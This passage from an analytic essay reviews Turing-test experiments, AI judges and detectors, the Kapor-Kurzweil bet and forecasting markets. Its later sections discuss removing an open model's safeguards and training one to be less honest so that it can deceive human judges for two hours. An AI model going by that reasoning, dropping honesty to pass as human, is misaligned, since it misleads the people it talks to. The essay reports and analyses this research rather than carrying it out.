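In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a far larger project in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, on tasks ranging from captioning pictures to holding a conversation. For most tasks, the judges looked at finished work. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that readers of the conversations labelled the human side as human 66% of the time and the machine side as machine only 47% of the time.

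The result was very different when judges could ask their own questions. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app for three-party games of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the machine. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the human players tried to pass for machines.

Other things changed besides the live questioning. In the transcripts, the two sides chatted about set topics such as films and sport, and neither tried to expose the other. In the live games, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes answered a personal or unsafe question by saying it was an AI program. Its replies also differed from people's in length and timing, although the software cut off long answers and added delays.

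Zhang and colleagues then tried Llama-3-70B, an open model, with its safeguards switched off. In 188 new trials with 28 judges, people did not always catch it. So part of the judges' perfect score against GPT-3.5-Turbo came from how OpenAI had trained that model to behave, rather than from an inability to imitate people.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents in group chats of four. The members of each group talked for three minutes and then said which of the others were human. The agents ran on four open models small enough for a researcher's own computer. People's messages averaged 5.3 words. The agents' messages were more than three times as long, and each agent sent about three and a half times as many as each person. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents.

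Di Maio and colleagues give the human judges' accuracy as 72%, but they describe that measure in two ways. One is the share of answers that named every human in the room and nobody else. Guessing would give 12.5% on that measure, so 72% would be impressive. The other is accuracy in labelling individual players, in which case 72% would mean very little. Half of the players whom people labelled human were machines, so people mislabelled as many machines as they correctly labelled humans. Adding the humans they missed makes the total number of mistakes equal to the number of humans. Somebody who called everyone a machine would make the same number of mistakes and also score 72%. On either reading, people often took even these small, talkative models for humans.

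### A pass in Finnish

The newest model in any published test with human judges appears to be ChatGPT 5.2, tested in a Finnish experiment in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered their prediction that it would fail. Models have seen far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

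Thirty-six people completed the experiment online, each acting as judge and human foil at the same time. Each question a judge asked went to another participant and to ChatGPT, and both answers appeared on the screen together so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its response time. Judges had to ask at least three questions, with no maximum and no time limit.

In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were counted as undecided because they gave the lowest confidence rating. Excluding the undecided, the machine won 48% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 66%. As in Jones and Bergen's study, the machine passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is a weak requirement with 36 judges. If people could really pick out the human 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four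 times in five, though it would detect an ability like the one the judges showed in New Zealand.

To write the prompt, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for instructions that would make a language model answer credibly. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who replies briefly, hesitates, forgets details, is sometimes evasive and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This style is much the same as that of the prompts Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error, although Bergen had suggested that models might struggle to work out for themselves how to seem human.

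The researchers added one instruction, which told the model to make each answer about as long as the real person's. This removed a clue that people had in the Turing Hotel, and also gave the model some information about its rival. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge they cannot tell how much this helped.

Many judges relied on misleading evidence. Sixteen took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, citing it in 23 judgments made during the games. Two of those judgments were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges did a little better when they considered memories, feelings and tastes, where right answers outnumbered wrong ones. They also did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague had found that a language model knew the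 slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This gives some support to Kapor's argument about experience, provided the judge shares the experience in question.

### The dispute over time limits

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games explain the positive results. They argue that a judge in a hurry falls back on simple questions and that a machine can use up the time with long answers. They object to Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute limit as well as the usual five-minute one.

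Their judges wanted more than five minutes. The machine games lasted 14 minutes on average (median 12), and the man-woman games averaged 24. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues advise other experimenters to set aside about 44 minutes for a man-woman game and 23 for a machine game when booking rooms, but not to hold the judge to those times.

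That people like to take longer does not prove that they need to. To check, Temtsin and colleagues fitted a model that predicts whether a verdict is correct from the type of game and its duration:

log-odds of a correct verdict = −1.415 + 4.416 × (1 for a machine game, 0 for a man-woman game) + 0.001 × duration in seconds

The type of game mattered a great deal. Duration had no significant effect (P = 0.17), so the paper's own data don't support its explanation.

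The analysis doesn't refute it either. The coefficient of 0.001 means that ten more minutes would multiply the odds of a correct verdict by about e^0.6, or 1.8, which is a substantial effect if real. Nearly all the information about duration comes from the man-woman games, because the judges made only one mistake in the machine games, too few to show much about how duration affects accuracy. The judges also chose when to stop. If they kept going when they were unsure, the long games would be the difficult ones, which would hide any benefit of the extra time.

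Experiments that fixed the time, or removed the limit for a better model, are more informative. GPT-5 and LLaMa both won more than half of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, even though the judges had slightly more time than the New Zealand judges took on average. In Finland, where sessions lasted 30 to 100 minutes, people did no better than chance. A five-minute limit therefore cannot explain the difference between a win rate of 3% and one above 50%.

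Time may still matter, though less. In Zhang and colleagues' games with Llama-3-70B, judges got better at detecting the machine as the number of exchanges rose. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the margin in the fifteen-minute games was narrower than GPT-4.5's in the five-minute games, but the change of model may explain the difference.

The length of a session is also a poor measure of how much questioning took place. The Finnish judges asked a median of only five questions, since they spent much of the session answering other people's questions or waiting. That is barely more than the four or so messages a judge typically sent each player in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and fewer than the roughly eleven in the fifteen-minute games. No published experiment seems to have put a recent model through fifty or a hundred questions from someone determined to expose it.

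### Could a better judge have told them apart?

People may fail to spot the machine because its messages contain no usable clues, or because they overlook the clues that are there. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They gave an AI system 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and it had to decide which conversation in each pair was with a human.

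The original judges had been right in 55% of these games across all the machines, including ELIZA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% of the pairs correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, reached 89%.

The persona prompt made a large difference to everyone except GPTZero:

| Judge | Accuracy without a persona | Accuracy with a persona |
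|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero was about equally accurate in both cases. It did badly only with ELIZA, which it identified 59% of the time, while the two language models identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

The shy teenager's messages did differ from a real person's in ways that software could measure, so the models should be called "indistinguishable to these judges" rather than simply "indistinguishable". But a person reading a chat window can't use GPTZero's method, and the two systems that read for meaning, as a person would, were right less than 60% of the time when the models used the persona. Those two systems had advantages over the original judges, because they were released after the models they were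 judging and, as Hager and colleagues note, may have been trained on text from those models. However, they could not ask their own questions. Longer conversations did not consistently make the task easier for any of the detectors.

Other researchers have found that AI judges perform very poorly. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. In the Turing Hotel, the AI agents' accuracy was 47%, well below the humans', because they labelled too many players human. GPT-4o made the same error when judging transcripts in a 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues. Inverse Turing Bench makes the judge choose between two conversations, so a judge that finds everybody human must still decide which seems more human. This format and the use of newer models may explain part of the difference.

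### Which differences explain the conflict

The table sets the live experiments side by side. All were three-party tests except the Turing Hotel.

| Study | Machine | Instructions | Time | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal language | No limit, mean 14 minutes | 37, in person | Machine won 1 of 37 |
| Ten-game study | ChatGPT-4 | – | 7 minutes | 10 | Machine won 1 of 10 |
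| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Random personal profile | 1 to 20 exchanges | Phone app | Machine never won |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Safeguards off | Up to 8 exchanges | 28, phone app | Machine sometimes won |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Four small open models | Various personalities | 3 minutes | 17, online groups | Half of those labelled human were machines |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Shy 19-year-old | 5 minutes | Students and paid workers, online | Machine won 73% |
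| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | Shy 19-year-old | 15 minutes | Paid workers, online | Machine won 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Casual Finn, written by the model | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 36, online | Machine won 16, lost 17, 3 undecided |

In the experiments that the machine clearly lost, judges never faced GPT-4.5 or a later leading model that had been told to write casually. This is the simplest explanation for the conflicting results, and comparisons within single studies support it. The persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and GPT-4.5 did much better than LLaMa with the same persona. An older model with a formal prompt did badly in the New Zealand experiment, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

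However, GPT-4-Turbo did worse than these two factors would predict. GPT-4o, also an older model, won 21% of its games in Jones and Bergen's study with almost no instructions, and even ELIZA won 23%. If GPT-4-Turbo's true win rate had been 21%, the chance of it winning at most one of its 37 games would have been about 0.2%. The formal prompt or instant replies may have made it easier to spot than a model with no persona. Or the New Zealand judges and foils may have been better. They had practised and came to a laboratory to play a single game without being hurried, while Jones and Bergen's participants played eight rounds online.

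This second possibility matters because it would also apply to new models. More committed foils or more skilful judges might have reduced GPT-4.5's lead. Zhang and colleagues tested 33 AI experts on finished texts and found them better than other people at recognising machines, though no better at recognising humans. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that judges who had played more games were more accurate. Feedback helped Zhang and colleagues' judges only slightly, and the improvement was not significant.

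Language does not seem to be the obstacle that Segersven and Henttonen expected, at least for Finnish. The three-party format cannot explain the conflicting results either, because machines have both won and lost in it.

A decisive experiment would separate the factors that these studies changed all at once. It could use the New Zealand procedure, in person and with a bonus for judges and foils who succeed. It could randomly assign each game an old or a current model, a formal or a casual prompt, and a short or a long interrogation. It would be better to fix the number of questions, say at five or fifty, than the number of minutes, and to stop judges from finishing early. Man-woman games with people from the same group would supply Copeland's benchmark.

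Answering the main question would not take many games. If a current model with a casual prompt won half the time and GPT-4-Turbo with the formal prompt won 3%, about fifteen games of each would show the difference four times out of five. Measuring the effect of longer questioning would take many more games. Detecting a fall in the machine's win rate from 60% to 50% with the same reliability would require nearly 400 games of each length, or almost 1,600 people if every game had new players, as in New Zealand.

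## Would the recent results win the Kapor-Kurzweil bet?

No published experiment meets the terms that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on in 2002, so none wins the bet for Kurzweil. The main reason is that the conversations are too short. The longest games in Jones and Bergen's study lasted fifteen minutes, while each judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate. Some of the other differences matter less than they seem to.

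### The terms and the experiments

| | The wager | Closest published experiments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 15 minutes for two players together, or no limit but a median of five questions | Large |
| Judges and foils | A committee with a seat for each bettor picks them | Students, volunteers and paid online workers | Depends on the committee |
| Candidates | One computer, three foils | One machine, one foil | Small |
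| Judge's answer | A verdict on all four, and a ranking | A choice between two | Small |
| Safeguards | The committee writes rules against cheating | Mostly unsupervised online games | Moderate |
| Official session | A committee member or the Long Now Foundation calls it | None | Formal, but it decides the bet |

In the fifteen-minute games, a judge typically sent each player about eleven messages. At that pace, a judge could send about 90 in a two-hour interview, and probably more, with only one conversation to follow. In 2022, before Jones and Bergen chose fifteen minutes, Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he didn't think a test of that length would be sufficient. He attributed the fifteen-minute test to Turing, who had mentioned five minutes.

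A long interview is dangerous for a machine because one bad reply can expose it. Suppose that one reply in a hundred gives it away for certain, for example by admitting that it is an AI. The chance of getting through an interview without such a reply is

0.99¹¹ ≈ 90% for 11 replies

0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40% for 90 replies

A flaw that hardly shows in fifteen minutes could easily lose the bet. If one reply in 100 gave the machine away and three judges asked 90 questions each, it would have only about a 36% chance of avoiding such a reply with at least two of them. To get through a single interview nine times out of ten, it could make only about one such reply in 850. Nobody seems to have measured how often recent models make mistakes like this over two hours of hostile questioning.

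A current language model should at least not have the memory problem that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had. Ninety exchanges at Jones and Bergen's limit of 300 characters per message come to about 10,000 words, which the model can reread before every reply.

The effect of the choice of judges is harder to assess, because Kapor and Kurzweil left that choice to the committee. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on the year in which an AI could pass a high-quality Turing test, lists their wager as one possible standard. One trader there takes "high quality" to mean that the judges are AI experts and the foils have science doctorates, but the wager requires neither. Its only restrictions on the foils are that they must not be enhanced humans and that the judges must not know them, so a committee could in principle choose the same sort of people as Jones and Bergen did.

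Kapor's side would surely object. Another trader pointed out that judges who mistake the machine for the human more than half the time would do better to choose at random. Even random choices would give the computer a 56% chance of passing a trial, so Kapor needs judges who do clearly better than chance. His representative on the committee would presumably look for people who know what mistakes language models make.

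A rough calculation suggests that the number of candidates and the method of scoring are smaller differences than they seem. It uses the same bell-curve model that turned GPT-4's two-party scores into an estimated win rate. It assumes that the computer keeps a given win rate against each foil for the full two hours, that the foils are equally convincing on average, and that each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

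| Win rate against one foil | Chance of passing a trial | Chance of passing at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 41% | 37% |
| 50% | 56% | 59% |
| 59% (GPT-5, fifteen minutes) | 71% | 79% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5, five minutes) | 88% | 96% |

A computer that does well against one foil would therefore probably do well against three. The result depends on how many candidates each judge labels as machines. If each judge labelled two, the computer with a 59% win rate would pass 66% of trials, and if each labelled three, it would pass only 27%. But judges who know that there is exactly one computer have no reason to label more than one candidate as a machine. The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that the computer would keep the same win rate for two hours.

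Most of the published games took place online, where a bored foil could cheat by pasting in a chatbot's answer, and a judge by asking one for advice. There is no sign that this happened often, but either would break the wager's definition of a human. Temtsin and colleagues avoided most of the problem by bringing people into a laboratory. The committee's balance of interests is harder to copy. In each published study, one research team chose the machine, its instructions, the judges and the foils, whereas in an official session, whoever enters the machine has to accept judges and foils that the other side helped to choose.

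### Kurzweil's long run of claims

Kurzweil did not expect the question to be settled all at once. In his 2014 response to Goostman, he quoted a forecast that there would be premature claims and that machines would have "long since" reached the threshold by the time there was broad agreement. He thought Goostman had begun the period of premature announcements.

Since large language models arrived, Kurzweil has made much the same prediction, that people will claim the test has been passed for some period before everybody agrees, though the length of that period varies. Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future* transcribes a talk he gave at the South by Southwest festival shortly before his 2024 book came out. He said that some people thought GPT-4 already passed, and that such claims would continue for perhaps two or three years until everybody accepted them. The interviewer reminded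 him that he had a very specific definition of the test and asked when a machine would meet it. Kurzweil replied that the test was "actually not that significant" and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as one machine able to do everything any human can, mattered much more. Ten years earlier, he had said that the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence in a machine.

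In June 2024 Kurzweil stood by his 2029 prediction but said that a machine would probably pass sooner, according to Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). His fullest recent statement about the bet is in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), from a podcast recorded on 12 March 2025. He described a period of about five years in which some people would claim that a machine had passed and others would doubt it. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would be convinced by 2029. He also said that machines couldn't yet do everything the test requires, such as keeping up a consistent personality.

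Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results later that month. Kurzweil does not appear to have claimed the money since, and Kapor has apparently made no public comment on the results.

Kurzweil's forecast fits events fairly well, but it would be hard for events to contradict it before 2029. He predicted a period of doubt followed by agreement, so the forecast holds whether critics reject a result or accept it. It also doesn't help decide which claims are premature, which he and Kapor can judge only by the rules of their bet.

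### Has a machine passed in substance?

Many people think language models have already passed the Turing test. Rao (2026) made this claim in *AI has passed the Turing test*, published in The Week in June 2026, and Popular AI (2026) was just as definite that October in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*.

There is a good argument for these headlines, since Turing's 1950 game has one machine, one foil and no minimum length, and GPT-4.5 did better in it than the real people did. Kapor and Kurzweil added the two hours, the three foils and the ranking. Someone who cares about Turing's game rather than the $20,000 bet can reasonably ignore those requirements.

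The new results also avoid some of the objections that undermined the claim that Goostman had passed. Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, was among those who rejected the 30% rule, but GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on that rule. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* required judges to do no better than chance in an open-ended, wide-ranging conversation. Jones and Bergen's judges could raise any subject and did no better than chance against GPT-4.5. But most of them made small talk, and a conversation can't range very widely in four messages.

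People who say that no machine has passed usually have a harder test in mind. In *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the Long Now Foundation expected two-hour interviews to allow much deeper conversation and make the computer much easier to identify. Traders on Manifold were similarly divided over the GPT-4.5 results. One said the games were far too short for the market's criteria but were still strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or would very soon. Another called the result a useful data point from the opposite end of the spectrum.

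The second trader is closer to the truth. The result makes a pass more likely, since a machine that failed in five minutes would have had no chance in two hours. But Kapor bet that a determined judge with plenty of time would find something a machine could not imitate, and no experiment has yet tested a recent model under those conditions. The lack of such a test is not evidence for Kapor either.

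WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) found the refusals to accept Goostman's pass odd and compared them to feeling that a weaker football team hasn't really won when it wins on penalties. Penalties decide a match because both teams agreed to them beforehand. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed to two-hour interviews and a committee, so in their case the comparison favours Kapor.

### Who would enter a machine?

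To win, Kurzweil needs somebody to hold a session and enter a machine that can deceive people for two hours. Several traders on Manifold doubt that this will happen. One sold their shares because a pass would require somebody to bother with the test and somebody to build a leading model that was "deeply misaligned", meaning it pursued aims its makers didn't want. This trader argued that companies now keep their models from appearing human, so a pass could come years after models become capable of it. Another wrote that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules.

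The experiments so far suggest that these traders are too pessimistic. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are commercial models, and the researchers got them to pose as people with written instructions alone, without retraining them. ChatGPT 5.2 even wrote most of its own instructions. Posing as a person isn't a sign of misalignment either, because the judges know that one of the players is a machine trying to pass as human. The machine deceives them only in the sense that a poker player deceives opponents.

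Honesty training could still expose the machine in a longer test. In Zhang and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes answered a personal question by saying it was an AI program. A judge with two hours can ask the machine repeatedly what it is, or invent an emergency in which the truth seems to matter. If even one in a hundred replies reveals that it is an AI, the odds calculated above apply.

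An open-weight model offers a way round this, because anyone can download it and train it to be less honest without the developer's help. With only a persona prompt, one such model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, won 56% of its five-minute games overall and 56% of its fifteen-minute games (84 of 151). If it could keep that up for two hours, it would pass about two trials in three. Zhang and colleagues switched off the safeguards of the smaller Llama-3-70B, and their judges sometimes failed to identify it as an AI.

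So companies' honesty training cannot by itself prevent an entry. It is less clear whether a modified open model would be good enough. Zhang and colleagues' judges got better at spotting Llama-3-70B as the conversations grew longer, and paid workers picked LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human somewhat less often in fifteen-minute games than in five-minute ones. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious step of training an open model specifically for two-hour imitation games.

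Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Each trial takes 42 hours of people's time, with three judges spending eight hours each and three foils spending six, so a session of three trials takes 126 hours. That is less than the 198 hours for Jones and Bergen's experiment, which had two people in each of its 396 fifteen-minute games. At $50 an hour, the participants in a session would cost about $6,300, plus whatever the committee spent on supervision and equipment.

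Motivation may be a bigger problem, because the stake goes to charity rather than to whoever prepares the machine. But the Loebner Prize attracted programs every year with a few thousand dollars, and a computer that won the first Long Bets wager would be far better known than most Loebner winners. Kurzweil, who works at Google, could also prepare a machine himself by picking an existing model and writing a prompt for it.

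Kapor's side might have some control over that prompt. Under the rules, the committee writes specific instructions for every participant, including the computer. This was probably a formality in 2002, but a language model follows instructions in plain English, so Kapor's representative could now help write part of the prompt. The committee could not forbid an invented life story, which the rules allow, but it might try to forbid evasive answers or require replies of a certain length.

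If nobody enters a machine, the bet could still end with a concession, which one Manifold trader considered the most likely outcome. Another trader thought either man might concede. Kurzweil might do so because nobody had built a machine to pose as a human, and Kapor because he believed machines were capable of passing even if nobody had made one do it. Forecasters answering Barnett's Metaculus question have put Kurzweil's chances at 85%, so most of them apparently expect someone to enter a suitable machine.

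### A machine that answers too well

A judge might identify the computer only because it knows more than any human could. The judges in the ten-game experiment gave roughly this reason for recognising ChatGPT-4.

Judges say whether each candidate is human or machine, and Kapor and Kurzweil made no exception for a machine that is identified because it is too good. Under the rules, a computer caught this way loses that judge's vote. A trader on Manifold recalled somebody suggesting that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the AI was not "dumb enough". The trader disagreed, because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely, which takes more than intelligence.

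The trader is right about Kapor, who doubted that a machine could ever "paint a picture which can fool a human judge". Kurzweil has never disputed the point. In 2002 he accepted that a machine would need to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass, and in 2025 he told TWiT that it "has to dumb itself down", since a judge would easily spot a computer that did four days' work in 40 seconds. Turing's own example of a slow and wrong answer to a sum supports this view. The letter and spirit of the bet therefore don't conflict on this question.

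It would also be unworkable to make an exception for correct verdicts reached because the witness seemed to know too much. Many of Jones and Bergen's judges could give no reason for their verdicts beyond a feeling, and others had several reasons, so Kurzweil's side could dispute almost every verdict it lost.

Hiding knowledge is also part of the skill being tested, and it gets harder as the conversation goes on. Any model can say that it doesn't speak French, but over two hours it also has to avoid laughing at a French pun or revealing anything else that such a person wouldn't know. That requires something close to the consistent personality that Kurzweil said machines still lacked.

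Kurzweil's best argument for an exception would be the clause that allows changes if the rules don't fit Turing's intent. The clause describes that intent as "determining human-level intelligence in a machine" and does not mention imitation. A computer that fails only because it knows too much arguably has at least human-level intelligence, so a rule that fails it might seem to defeat the purpose. But although a pass demonstrates human-level intelligence under Kurzweil's rules, nothing in them implies that a failure demonstrates the lack of it. Turing himself allowed that a thinking machine might play badly, and a test that misses some intelligent machines can still be reliable about the ones that pass.

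Kapor could use the same clause to make the test harder. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the traditional Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a replacement. If Kapor agreed, he could say that even two hours of conversation do not determine human-level intelligence, and ask for a harder test. That would go too far. In 2002 both men treated a well-run conversation as enough, so he would be replacing the bet rather than correcting it.

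These arguments would matter most if Kapor or Kurzweil became unavailable before the end of 2029, because the committee's third member might then have to decide what Turing intended.

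## Did the milestone come earlier or later than forecast?

Few of the people who predicted when a machine would pass the Turing test specified how long the conversation should last or who should judge it, and whether their forecasts were right depends on those details. In five-minute games, the milestone came in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen released *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. That was 25 years after the date Turing gave in 1950 and 15 years before the date a typical AI researcher gave in a 2009 survey. Nobody seems to have tried a two-hour interrogation by determined judges on a recent model, so there is no date yet for that version of the test.

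The lower the pass mark, the earlier the milestone was reached. In 1950 Turing forecast only that average judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reached that figure in 2014, with generous scoring, and GPT-4 reached it comfortably in two-party tests in 2023. Turing was therefore between 14 and 25 years too optimistic. In 1952 he said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. That forecast is still open, but if five-minute games count, it was 27 years too pessimistic.

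### Kurzweil's four books

In the chronology of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he narrowed this to 2029, by which time he expected computers to pass apparently valid versions of the test routinely. He also expected widespread reports of computers passing by 2019, but in tests that knowledgeable observers would not accept. He still predicted the end of the 2020s in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

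Kurzweil's date therefore changed once, in the 1990s, and has stayed the same for 25 years. His 1990 range was right about the short test, but a fifty-year range is easy to get right. His 1999 forecast for 2019 is more revealing because it is more specific. By 2019 there had been one famous claim that a program, Goostman, had passed, and observers had rejected it much as he expected. But reports of programs passing became widespread only after 2022, with large language models, so the period of disputed claims began a few years later than he thought.

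Of the forecasts made before 2010, Kurzweil's 2029 is the closest to March 2025. He deserves some credit, though he expected engineers to reach the milestone by copying the brain. His forecast hasn't been proved right yet, because he meant a rigorous test like the bet's, and 2029 is still three years away.

### What the experts were asked

The main survey in which experts were asked about the Turing test by name took place in March 2009, at a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies, and all but four were actively doing AI research.

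The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans altogether. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article on the survey, describes passing the Turing test as conversing well enough to be taken for a person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

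If the five-minute games count, the milestone came 15 years before the median date. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 20% chance by March 2025, so a typical respondent would have been surprised but not astonished. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. Other AI researchers might therefore have named even later dates.

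But when some respondents asked in 2009 which Turing test the question meant, the researchers told them to consider a one-hour version, because chatbots might exploit the five-minute one. Their forecasts are still unresolved, since no published experiment has had each judge question a recent model for an hour. The other respondents may have had either version in mind, or neither.

Several respondents expected the Turing test to be a late milestone. One thought Nobel-level science would be easier, because a machine in a Turing test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought the machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. Goertzel and colleagues added that nobody had a compelling reason to spend time and money teaching a computer to disguise its abilities. Traders on Manifold now make a similar argument about the Kapor-Kurzweil bet. The objection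 turned out to be weak, at least for short conversations, because the companies that built GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had other reasons to train them on human writing, and the models then needed about a paragraph of instructions to disguise their abilities.

The experts also doubted that money would help much. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for research, they changed their dates by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow progress by drawing scholars into administration. They expected breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated researchers. A strong majority thought that designs combining several techniques would contribute more than any single technique. Companies spent heavily to train the very large neural networks that passed the short test, which suggests that the experts underestimated both money and neural networks.

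Other surveys of the period asked different questions, although people often cite them as forecasts of the Turing test. Goertzel and colleagues describe the two earliest surveys in the table below, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* covers the 2011 one, and the last comes from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

| Survey | Who answered | What had to happen | Main answer |
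|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Hand-picked academics | Computers simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
| Bruce Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | Most said within half a century |
| AGI-11 conference, 2011 | 60 attendees | AGI | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts, 31% of those invited | A machine does most human jobs as well as a typical person | Median 2040 |

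None of these forecasts shows whether the Turing test milestone came early, because a chatbot can pass for a shy teenager and still be unable to do most jobs.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, almost identical to the dates for the Turing test in the 2009 survey. This may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that many experts treated the Turing test as another name for human-level AI. If so, the 2009 respondents were not really forecasting a five-minute chat, and GPT-4.5's success does not show that they were too pessimistic.

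### Why Metaculus and Manifold disagree

Since 2020, forecasters have also given running odds on the Kapor-Kurzweil bet itself. On Metaculus, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's question put Kurzweil's chances at 85% in November 2025, about the same as the roughly 88% some years earlier. The odds were much closer to even on Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60% in July 2025, and *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a similar market at 52% that November.

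The resolution criteria may explain some of the gap, but not most of it. The 60% market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and the market's creator confirmed that no other Turing test will count. Traders who think machines are good enough must still allow for the chance that nobody enters one. But Manifold also had a market with the same wording as the Metaculus question, and its traders gave Kurzweil only 55%.

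The two sites also combine opinions differently. Metaculus reports the median of people's probabilities, with more weight on recent forecasts. On Manifold the price depends on how much people are willing to stake, and a stake on this bet may be tied up until the end of 2029. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure in November 2025 could have bought shares at 52% that they thought were worth 85%. Their expected gain would have been 63%, or only about 13% a year over four years, and a good trader can often do better on questions that close sooner. This may explain why the price stays wrong, if it is wrong, but not why it is low rather than high.

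A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), suggests that the 85% is an outlier. "Long" means at least two hours, and "informed" means that the judges and human foils have expert knowledge of current AI and its weaknesses. "Adversarial" means that the judges try to unmask the machine while the foils try to show that they are human. The test is meant to require common sense, great skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do.

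In October 2025 the median forecast for this test was 10 May 2029, with 175 forecasters, and the middle half of the probability ran from November 2026 to October 2033. A straight line between the median and the later date gives

50% + 25% × (8 months / 53 months) ≈ 54%

by the end of 2029. So on the same site and in the same month, forecasters gave about 54% to a long test before 2030 and 85% to the bet.

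The bet is easier because its judges don't have to be experts, but harder because somebody has to arrange an official session in time. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 31 percentage points in the bet's favour. Different people answered the two questions, and some who answered the one about the bet may have thought more about what machines will be able to do than about whether anyone will hold the session.

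The odds of passing a session also make 85% look too high. If a session requires two passes in three trials, even a perfect imitator would fail about four sessions in ten. Somebody also has to enter a suitable machine first. Further sessions or a concession by Kapor would raise Kurzweil's chances, but Manifold's range of 52% to 60% is easier to defend.

Manifold's traders have been less sensible about a broader question, when an AI will exist that can pass any high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The market's average forecast moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. A small chance of a very late date can raise an average well above the median. When the average was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities and found a 62% chance of 2029 or earlier. But the latest year on offer is 2049, so an average of 2046 leaves at most about a 15% chance of 2029 or earlier.

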